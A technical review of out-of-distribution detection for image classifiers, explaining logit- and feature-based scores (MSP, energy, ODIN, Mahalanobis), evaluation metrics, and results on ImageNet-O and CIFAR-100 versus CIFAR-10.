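# How well out-of-distribution scores detect images of new classes that resemble the training classes

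## Detecting images of classes a classifier was never taught

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list, which comes from its training data. In use, it will eventually receive a photograph of something not on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting such photographs so that the system can decline to label them. Classes on the list are known classes, and their images are in-distribution, while all other classes are novel classes, and their images are out-of-distribution.

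Most experiments on this problem take their known classes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as violins and scuba divers. ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. The remaining classes are a convenient source of new classes because their images were collected through the same process.

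### From photograph to label

Take a photograph of a T-Rex and a classifier with the ImageNet-1K classes, which include triceratops but not T-Rex. Most of the network's layers serve to turn the pixels into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents the image just before the final layer. The final layer turns the feature vector into logits, one raw number per known class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

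$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

For simplicity, suppose there are only three known classes (triceratops, elephant and lizard) and the T-Rex photograph produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the classifier outputs "triceratops" with apparent confidence. The output must be one of the known classes because their probabilities always add up to 100% and there is no output for "none of these".

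Lowering all three logits by 4, to 1, −2 and −3, doesn't change the probabilities. If low logits for every class are a sign that no known class fits, softmax erases that sign. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, preferred the largest logit to the largest probability for roughly this reason.

The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so classifiers are often highly confident about meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Yet in about 90% of random pairings of a real digit with a noise image, the real digit got the higher probability. The probability was therefore useless as an estimate of how likely the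 label was to be right, but still fairly good for ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

An OOD score only has to rank images. It gives each image $x$ a single number, $s(x)$. Papers differ on its sign; here, higher means more familiar. If $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the system gives the predicted class; otherwise, it rejects the image. What rejection means depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a human, steering towards a safe state, or just making no prediction.

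Many scores are post-hoc, meaning they do not require retraining the classifier. They fall into two main families. Maximum softmax probability and the energy score use the logits, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance compare the image's feature vector with those of training images. Some scores, such as virtual-logit matching (ViM), use both logits and feature vectors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither logit scores nor feature scores measure whether an image shows a new class. A logit score measures roughly how clearly one known label beats the others, and a feature score measures how unusual the image's features are. A classifier trained on cats and dogs had no reason to learn anything about airplanes, and it may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens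 to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

They support this with a small experiment in which they trained a network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a Mahalanobis score ranked an image from a training class above an image of a dog in only 53.7% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Switching to logits does not help here, because the network computes them from the same features. Three classes is an extreme case, however, and a network with a thousand classes has to learn finer distinctions.

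Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet-1K networks. They gave a linear classifier the features of known and novel images, along with labels saying which were which, which no real detector has. On the harder test sets, the classifier still could not separate the two cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible. That seems a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might have done better on the same features, but the result does suggest that part of the difficulty lies in the features and that a better distance measure won't remove it.

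### Near and far, and who decides

For a classifier trained on triceratops but not T-Rex, a picture of a T-Rex is a near-distribution image (near-OOD) because it belongs to a new class that closely resembles a known one. A close-up photograph of a texture, with no object in it, is far-distribution for the same classifier. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the triceratops and T-Rex pair to distinguish its own test images, ImageNet-O, from the textures, scenes and synthetic blobs of earlier tests. It argues that a detector could pass some of those earlier tests using local image statistics alone, without recognizing what the picture shows.

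Most people would sort those two examples the same way, but there is no agreed measure of "near" for less clear cases. Li and colleagues define "near" only as similar in some way.

One way to measure how closely a novel class resembles the known classes is by taxonomy. The ImageNet classes sit in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree, so that "elephant" lies under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". For each candidate novel class, Vaze and colleagues added up the path lengths through this tree to all 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 candidates with the smallest totals became the "hard" set and the 1,000 with the largest became the "easy" set. A novel class that closely resembles one known class can still get a large total if it lies far from all the others. For birds, they used a measure closer to appearance, based on how much a novel species overlaps with any known species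 in 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast.

Another option is to compare the images themselves. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) measured the distance from each test image to its closest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. This method detects resemblances that the tree misses. For instance, nearly every ImageNet-21K image labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one. However, the measured distance depends on which network supplies the features.

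The third option is to use difficulty as the criterion. Hendrycks and colleagues kept images that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had assigned to a known class with high confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs dozens of detection methods on common test sets, sorts those sets into near and far by content when there are few known classes. For ImageNet, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that label meanings gave no clear line between near and far, so they measured how well detectors did on each test set and labeled the difficult ones near. Under that rule, near images are harder by definition, so their difficulty is not a finding.

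*OpenOOD*, the 2022 paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues that introduced the first version of the benchmark, used a different rule. It called a set near if it differed from the training images only in its classes, and far if it also had an obviously different style. By that rule, the plant photographs from iNaturalist and the everyday photographs from OpenImage-O were near, but version 1.5 lists both as far. A result on "near-OOD images" therefore means little unless the reader knows which images were used.

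An image's style is separate from its class. A pencil drawing of a triceratops looks nothing like the training photographs, but triceratops is a training class, so the correct output is still "triceratops". Zhang and colleagues similarly say that a blurry dog is a dog. Researchers call a change in appearance with the same classes covariate shift, and a change in class semantic shift. A detector that reacted only to style would wrongly reject the drawing and wrongly accept a crisp photograph of a T-Rex, which is not a training class.

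It isn't always clear whether a class is new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it isn't obvious whether a cat is a new class or an unusual example of an old one. They also describe a competing version of the task, failure detection, where the goal is to detect wrong predictions whether or not the image belongs to a training class. A misclassified image of a triceratops, a training class, counts as out-of-distribution in failure detection, but a system for detecting new classes should accept it.

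### Three measures of a score

Suppose a test of two OOD scores, A and B, uses 20 images of known classes and 5 of novel ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and all the values are invented.

| | 20 known images | 5 novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | eighteen between 70 and 90, then 25 and 20 | 60, 50, 40, 30, 10 |
| Score B | eight between 70 and 90, then twelve at 52, 51, 50 and so on down to 41 | 60, 55, 30, 20, 10 |

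AUROC is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random novel one. There are 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs. With score A, eighteen known images score higher than all five novel ones, which makes 90 pairs, and the other two each score higher than only the novel image at 10. That gives 92 pairs out of 100, an AUROC of 92%. With score B, eight known images score higher than the novel images at 60 and 55, and all twenty score higher than the other three. That gives 8 + 8 + 60 = 76 pairs, an AUROC of 76%. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

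FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, here 19 of the 20. Lower is better. For score A, that threshold is 25, which also admits four of the five novel images, so its FPR95 is 80%. For score B, the threshold is 42, which admits only the novel images at 60 and 55, so its FPR95 is 40%. Random guessing accepts known and novel images at the same rate, so its FPR95 is 95%.

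Score A wins clearly on AUROC, then, and loses just as clearly on FPR95. The full name of AUROC, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, points to the explanation. The curve records what happens at every possible threshold, and the two curves cross:

| Known images accepted | Novel images accepted, score A | Novel images accepted, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 40% |
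| 95% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |

A is the better choice if rejecting one known image in ten is acceptable, because it then accepts no novel images, but B is better if only one in twenty can be rejected. The best choice among real scores can also depend on the metric. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on DINOv3, a very large image network, and the score with the lowest FPR95 did not have the highest AUROC.

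*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) recommends reporting a fixed-threshold measure alongside AUROC or any similar summary, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. It also says the threshold should not depend on the novel images in the final test, since they are not available in advance in real use. FPR95 meets that condition if its threshold is set using only known images, as it is above.

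The third measure is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve comes from flagging images as novel one at a time, starting with the least familiar. Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, and recall is the share of all novel images flagged so far. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each point where a novel image is flagged. With score A those precisions are 1/1, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7, for an AUPR of about 70%. Score B gets 71%, so the two scores are almost equal on this measure.

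Chance for AUPR is the share of novel images in the test, here 5 out of 25, or 20%. Because chance changes with the mix of images, an AUPR reported without it is close to meaningless. AUPR also depends on which group counts as the positives, the images to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of ten everyday object classes, using photographs of scenes as the novel images. The AUPR was 97% with the novel images as positives, where chance was 67%, and 89% with the known images as positives, where chance was 33%. The AUROC was 95% either way.

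FPR95 can also mean two different things. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that a novel image passes as known, which is the sense used above. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as the positives, so their FPR95, taken literally, is the share of known images that the system rejects when it detects 95% of the novel ones.

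Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many test sets of supposedly novel images contain objects from known classes. None of the three measures can correct for this mislabeling, so they all penalize a score that correctly accepts such an image.

### What the network learned first

The same score can give very different results on two classifiers with the same 1,000 known classes, because the classifiers may have been trained differently. In the simplest case, a network is trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K alone, as Rozumnyi and colleagues' ResNet-50 was. In pretraining, the network first learns from other, usually much larger data, with or without labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the known classes and adjusts the network's weights. One of Rozumnyi and colleagues' vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches, using attention instead of convolution)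 was pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

Rozumnyi and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINOv3, which means they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new final layer on top of its features. Training on the known classes therefore affects only the logits and leaves the feature vectors unchanged.

Pretraining also makes it less clear which classes are novel. A class counts as novel if it is missing from the classifier's final list of classes, but the network may have been trained on it earlier under its own label. Vaze and colleagues noticed this with a vision transformer that did better on their novel classes than its accuracy on the known ones would predict. Its pretraining data, ImageNet-21K, had included those novel classes.

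## ImageNet-O: near-chance detection with softmax confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from images of new classes, choosing ones that a standard classifier had labeled with high confidence. Their paper came out in 2019 and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2021. Softmax confidence from the common convolutional networks of the time separated these images from images of known classes about as well as guessing.

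### Building a test set from one network's mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K). They removed the images of all ImageNet-1K classes and ran a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet-1K labels on the rest. None of those labels should have been right, so any confident prediction was a mistake. They kept the images that led to such mistakes and selected 2,000 good photographs from them by hand.

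ImageNet-O is a collection of hard cases, so it doesn't measure how often a ResNet-50 makes confident mistakes on novel images. Its 2,000 images are about one in 6,400 of the ImageNet-21K images outside ImageNet-1K, but that fraction isn't the rate of such mistakes, because the hand selection also removed images that had passed the confidence filter.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the known images from 200 of the 1,000 classes, including triceratops, goldfish, honeycomb and jigsaw puzzle. The ImageNet-1K validation set, which is not used for training, has 50 images of each class, so there are 10,000 known images.

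They reported AUPR with the novel images as positives, so chance is the share of novel images in the test:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.67\%$$

The worst possible AUPR is not zero. Suppose a detector ranks every novel image as more familiar than every known one. It then flags all 10,000 known images before the first novel one, and its precision on reaching the $i$-th novel image is $i/(10{,}000+i)$. The average over all 2,000 novel images is

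$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{2{,}000}\frac{i}{10{,}000+i} \approx 8.8\%$$

Random guessing scores only about 8 AUPR points above the worst possible ranking but 83 points below a perfect one, so an AUPR one point below chance is a worse sign than it looks.

### Three scores from the same logits

Softmax confidence here means the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Two other scores, MaxLogit and energy, also need only the logits. For an image $x$ with logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, one per known class, the three scores are

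$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{e^{\max_k z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad \text{Energy}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

MaxLogit is the largest logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy so that lower means more familiar, then negate it for detection, which gives the formula above.

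Taking the logarithm of MSP gives a simple relationship between the three:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \text{MaxLogit}(x) - \text{Energy}(x)$$

The following invented logits, for a classifier with three known classes, show how the scores differ.

| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 |
| 9, 4, 4 | 0.987 | 9 | 9.01 |
| 9, 8, 8 | 0.576 | 9 | 9.55 |
| 10, 3, 3 | 0.998 | 10 | 10.00 |

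Adding 3 to each of the logits (6, 1, 1) gives (9, 4, 4). Softmax produces the same probabilities for both, but MaxLogit and energy rise by 3, so they can help separate known images from novel ones if known images tend to produce larger logits. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a classifier of ten everyday object classes. A photograph of a known class and a photograph of a house number got nearly identical MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

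MSP and energy also differ on the logits (9, 8, 8). MSP is low because the three logits are close together, but energy is higher than for (9, 4, 4) because the two runners-up add more to the sum. A classifier with many dog breeds among its known classes may give several breeds large logits when a photograph shows a dog whose breed is hard to make out. MSP would rank the photograph as unfamiliar, while energy would correctly rank it as familiar. But a novel animal that resembles three known ones could produce the same logits, and then MSP would give the better answer.

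Energy and MaxLogit are nearly the same for any image the classifier labels confidently. By the identity above, energy exceeds MaxLogit by exactly $-\log \text{MSP}$, which is 0.01 when MSP is 0.99 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. With 1,000 classes, the difference is at most $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, which occurs when all the logits are equal.

Whether energy or softmax confidence more often ranks known images above novel ones depends on the logits those images produce, but some papers argue from the mathematics alone that energy is better. Liu and colleagues point out that known images tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score. Log MSP is the difference between the two, so part of the signal cancels out. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), a paper on text classifiers, presents the same identity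 as a proof that energy outperforms softmax confidence. This seems too strong, because the identity only shows how the two scores differ.

Liu and colleagues also say that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, so a low energy score should mark an image of a kind that was rare in training. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class, and that this logit dominates the energy of a training image. But the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 3 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 3 without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't require familiar images to have higher energy scores, though training may well give them higher scores in practice.

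Their experiments moderately support using energy to detect images far from the known classes. With the ten-class classifier, energy cut the average FPR95 over six sets of novel images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers.

MaxLogit has a slightly different origin. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), it followed from the finding that ODIN, an earlier score, worked mainly because it undid the softmax. ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced, divides all logits by a large number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. For a large $T$, the top probability is approximately

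$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks images roughly by how far the top logit stands above the average. This helps when MSP is so close to 1 that the exponential has squeezed out the differences. The logits (10, 1, 1) and (6, 1, 1) have MSPs of 0.9998 and 0.987, but their top logits are 6 and 3.3 above the average. On the other hand, (6, 1, 1) and (9, 4, 4) are still tied, since the average rises along with the top logit. MaxLogit drops the average and breaks the tie.

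MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score all fail when an image of a new class produces a very high logit for one known class. Suppose a photograph of a T-Rex, a new class, gives logits of (10, 3, 3), where the first logit is for triceratops, a known class. A photograph of a real triceratops half hidden behind a tree gives (6, 1, 1). The T-Rex gets the higher value on all three scores, so each one ranks the two images in the wrong order. If the two photographs had the same logits, no score computed from logits alone could separate them.

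A network can produce such logits because its final layer computes each one as a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature vector. A few strong features with large weights for "triceratops" can produce a high logit even if the horns are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from ImageNet-A, a companion set of photographs that belong to known classes but that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. The network labeled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. Virtual-logit matching (ViM), a score from 2022, is based on the idea that the feature vector may still contain signs that something is wrong.

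### The results of 2019 to 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues got the following results on ImageNet-O with MSP as the score. All the networks had the same known classes, and chance performance was 16.67%.

| Network | Pretraining before ImageNet-1K | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 21.9% |
| ResNet-152 | none | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-50 | none | 19.5% |
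| Res2Net-152 | none | 23.9% |
| DeiT-small | none | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base | none | 24.8% |

ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and Res2Net changes ResNet's building blocks so that each processes the image at several scales. DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, but with heavy data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images in many ways.

Even the best result, an AUPR of 24.8%, was poor. Averaged over all levels of recall, about one in four flagged images belonged to a new class, compared with one in six for random flagging.

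More training data did not help by itself. Pretraining the ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scene images, moved its detection performance from slightly below chance to further below chance. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K did help, but Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the gain because ImageNet-O's images come from that collection, so the network might have already trained on them.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" concluded that changes in architecture were more promising than additional data. This fits its results on ImageNet-A better than those on ImageNet-O. On ImageNet-A, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, while switching to Res2Net-50 raised it to 14.6%. On ImageNet-O, pretraining raised AUPR by 5.7 points, while switching to Res2Net-50 raised it by only 3.3. The better results of Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base came from larger networks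 as well as different designs. DeiT-small and Res2Net-50 make a fairer comparison because they have similar numbers of parameters, and DeiT-small, the transformer, led by only 1.4 points.

Replacing MSP with MaxLogit made almost no difference. AUPR fell from 16.1% to 15.8% on a DenseNet-121 network and rose from 20.5% to 20.6% on a large ResNeXt-101 network. Across more than ten networks, MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP.

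That result is informative because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images for high softmax confidence, which depends only on the differences between logits. Many of the images could have had low logits for every known class, with even the highest being low but well above the others. MaxLogit would then have detected them. Since it did not, the top logits of the novel images were probably about as large as those of the known images. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report results for energy, but it probably would not have done much better on the same networks, because it is very close to MaxLogit on confidently labeled images.

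Two methods that require extra training were no better. One adds an output that learns to estimate the network's confidence, and its AUPR was 14.3%. The other also trains the network to predict an image's rotation. That method had helped with near-distribution images elsewhere, but its AUPR here was 16.2%, the same as the plain ResNet-50's.

### What selecting against ResNet-50 explains

The ResNet-50 result was to some extent inevitable because of how the images were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues kept images because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, then found that a ResNet-50's confidence did not reveal them as novel.

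An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a network has a confidence above 0.9 on 60% of known images, but on only 10% of novel ones. Within the group above 0.9, and again within the group below it, assume that known and novel images score equally well. A random known image then beats a random novel one 75% of the time:

$$0.1 \times (0.6 \times 0.5) + 0.9 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.75$$

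If we now discard every novel image with a confidence below 0.9, a known image can score higher than the remaining ones only if its confidence is also above 0.9. This is true of 60% of known images, and they score higher only half the time, so the AUROC is $0.6 \times 0.5$, or 30%. Selection alone has made a useful detector worse than guessing, since the network and the score are unchanged.

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 40.9% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, so the novel image was scored as more familiar than the known one in about 59% of pairs. This is more clearly below chance than an AUPR of 16.2%, though the two tests were probably not identical, because Chen and colleagues appear to have used known images from all 1,000 classes instead of 200. The result still fits this explanation, since images chosen to have high scores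 should produce an AUROC well below 50%.

Networks that had no part in the selection provide better evidence. If a ResNet-50's confident mistakes were specific to that network, another network would make different mistakes, and its confidence would work about as well on ImageNet-O as on ordinary novel images. In the invented example, a second network of the same quality with unrelated mistakes would still get 75% on the selected images.

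Hendrycks and colleagues report AUPRs of 15.2% for ResNet-18, 15.3% for SqueezeNet, 15.4% for AlexNet, 16.0% for ResNet-34 and 16.1% for DenseNet-121. All five are below chance and slightly below the 16.2% of ResNet-50, the network that the images were chosen to fool. The differences between the networks are too small to be meaningful, but ResNet-50 should have scored clearly lowest if selection against it fully explained the poor detection.

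Some of these networks are weak classifiers. AlexNet, from 2012, is much less accurate than ResNet-50, so it is presumably also less confident on known images, which would lower its result on any test. But being a weak classifier should only bring a detector down to chance. A network falls below chance only if it is more confident about the novel images than about the known ones.

So the networks probably share a weakness, which isn't so surprising because they learned the same 1,000 classes from the same 1.2 million photographs. It is less clear what that weakness is. They may rely on the same colors and textures, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue from the mistakes in ImageNet-A. In one of these, a network classified a dragonfly as a banana, apparently because of a yellow shovel nearby. The hand-picked images may also be unusually clear photographs of single objects, which could raise any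 network's confidence. And some may contain an object of a known class, a problem that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in many test sets of this kind. A filter for high confidence would tend to select such images, although the inspection by hand should have removed many of them.

The weakness also depends on training. Chen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on the same known classes with altered images, and its AUROC on ImageNet-O rose from 40.9% to 62.3%. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of what people recognize as shape. Chen and colleagues combined the phases of one training image with the amplitudes of another and kept the first image's label, so the network had to rely less on the amplitudes, which carry much of the texture.

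They take this as a sign that standard networks rely too heavily on amplitudes. That may be right, but ImageNet-O is a biased test of it. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images against a standard ResNet-50, which put the standard network at a disadvantage that the retrained one did not fully share. This explains part of the 21-point gain, but probably not all of it, since the images were not selected against ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 either, and both still did no better than guessing. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that several other kinds of augmentation, including one that replaces textures with those of paintings, hardly helped on ImageNet-O.

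### Other scores on convolutional networks in 2022

Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) made the first broad comparison of scores on ImageNet-O in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*. They tested MSP on many of the same networks as Hendrycks and colleagues. DPN-98, a large convolutional network, had the highest AUROC and AUPR, while ResNet-101 had the lowest FPR95.

They also tested the full version of ODIN, which uses the temperature and also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability before computing the score. The idea is that known images tend to gain more from this change than novel ones. The results were far better than any with MSP. The highest AUROC was 82.2%, with a ResNet-152. The highest AUPR was 60.3%, with VGG-16, an older network whose AUPR with MSP had been 16.6% in the earlier tests.

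However, these results are the best of ten for each network. Srivastava and colleagues tried temperatures of 100 and 1,000 with five sizes of pixel change, and used the novel images themselves to find the best combination. Hendrycks and colleagues had left ODIN out because it is tuned this way. With 2,000 novel images, chance variation in AUROC should be under one point, so luck among ten settings cannot account for a value as high as 82.2%. The pixel changes may have picked up a real difference between the two groups of images. But a system in use has no labeled novel images to tune on, so someone would need to repeat the test with settings fixed in advance before 82.2% could count as ODIN's performance.

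The best FPR95 was still high, since a system would have to reject 76.9% of known images to catch 95% of the novel ones. That result came from a ResNeXt-101 with no pixel changes.

The energy result in the same paper is weak evidence of how well energy works as a post-hoc score. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and used some ImageNet-O images during fine-tuning to push the energy scores of known and novel images apart. Even with this help, the AUROC was 70.4%. The AUPR was 13.1%, but they give no chance level for the test, so it can't be compared with the 16.67% above.

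Srivastava and colleagues also tried one method that uses no classifier, a normalizing flow, which estimates how probable each image is under the training data. Trained on TinyImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, the flow had an AUROC of about 78%, and two modifications expected to improve it lowered the AUROC to 74% and 70%. They note that flows tend to learn how neighboring pixels relate to each other rather than what an image shows. The 78% could therefore come from differences in how the two sets of images were shrunk. They left out Mahalanobis distance because they lacked the computing power to process the whole ImageNet training set, which the method requires.

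In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) limited each number in the feature vector to a range that was common in training, then computed the ordinary energy score. Many convolutional networks already store an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature, so the range $[\mu - \lambda\sigma,\ \mu + \lambda\sigma]$ requires no new data. For ResNet-50, Zhu, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.25. If a feature has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the upper limit is 0.9, so a value of 3.0 becomes 0.9. The final layer then computes the logits from the limited features.

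The reasoning is that extreme feature values are rare in training, so the classifier handles them unreliably. Limiting them also prevents one extreme feature from producing a very high logit alone. If the limit $\lambda$ is too large, the features don't change, and if it is too small, they lose the information that separates the classes.

This raised a ResNet-50's average AUROC from 85.8% with plain energy to 94.3% on four sets of mostly far images (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures). On ImageNet-O, it reached 64.5%, up from 56.7% for an earlier score that Zhu and colleagues do not name. That 56.7% is well above the 40.9% that Chen and colleagues found for a ResNet-50, and the difference could be due to the score, the training or both.

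Limiting extreme values probably helps less on ImageNet-O because it only works if the novel image has them. An image of a T-Rex whose features all lie within the normal range for a triceratops keeps its high logit. Even with the limits, a random ImageNet-O image was scored as more familiar than a random known image in more than a third of comparisons.

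## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested Mahalanobis distance, which Srivastava and colleagues had left out of their ImageNet-O tests. The paper used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and much smaller images than ImageNet-O's, with known classes from CIFAR-100 and novel classes from CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result on this pair.

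### Two similar sets of small photographs

Both datasets consist of small color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 different classes of animals, plants, household objects and vehicles. Some are close to CIFAR-10 classes. For example, the known classes bus, streetcar and pickup truck resemble the novel classes automobile and truck.

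Photographs of house numbers are far from the same classifier's training distribution. Fort and colleagues note that several methods had already reached an AUROC of nearly 99% on house numbers, 14 points higher than the best result on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are also similar by a measure that involves no detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared whole datasets using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. One of its measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. The distance from CIFAR-100 was 0.16 to CIFAR-10 and 0.62 to the house numbers.

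The known and novel classes overlap in places. The CIFAR-10 automobile class and the CIFAR-100 bus class both contain many vans. The novel images that the vision transformer scored as most familiar included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are CIFAR-100 classes, so the high scores were correct, but the test counted them as errors.

Fort and colleagues also tried the task by hand and got an AUROC of about 96%, but this doesn't show that the network had reached human level. They picked out the images that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they knew the names of the classes that were new to the network. They also gave only yes-or-no answers, for which AUROC is the average of the accuracies on the two groups of images. They might well have scored higher if they had been able to express degrees of confidence.

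### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score for finished classifiers. It starts by running the training images through the network and averaging the feature vectors $f(x_i)$ of each class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. The next step is to compute a single covariance matrix for all classes, which describes how far images typically lie from their own class mean in each direction:

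$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class would require much more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while the feature vector of a standard-size vision transformer has 768 numbers. The score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when the matrix is estimated from 500 points in 768 dimensions.

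For a new image, the score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, rescaled by the covariance:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $2^2/4 = 1$. If it differs by 2 in only the second feature, the squared distance is $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases, even though a difference of 2 is unremarkable in the first feature and very unusual in the second.

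The score assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that these distributions have different centers but the same shape. Under that assumption, a higher score means that the image's features are more probable under the nearest class. The logarithm of the probability density for class $c$ is

$$\log p(f \mid c) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; \tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \text{constant}$$

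The first two terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. The term $-\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The Gaussian model therefore gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. However, the Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term, which becomes very negative when the features are extreme, whichever class they resemble.

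Lee and colleagues use this connection to argue that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. The connection only suggests this, because features with many other distributions can also produce good softmax probabilities. They also showed that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as softmax, which is some evidence that the means and covariance describe the classes well. However, detection depends on how the features are distributed far from the class means, and classification accuracy is little evidence of that.

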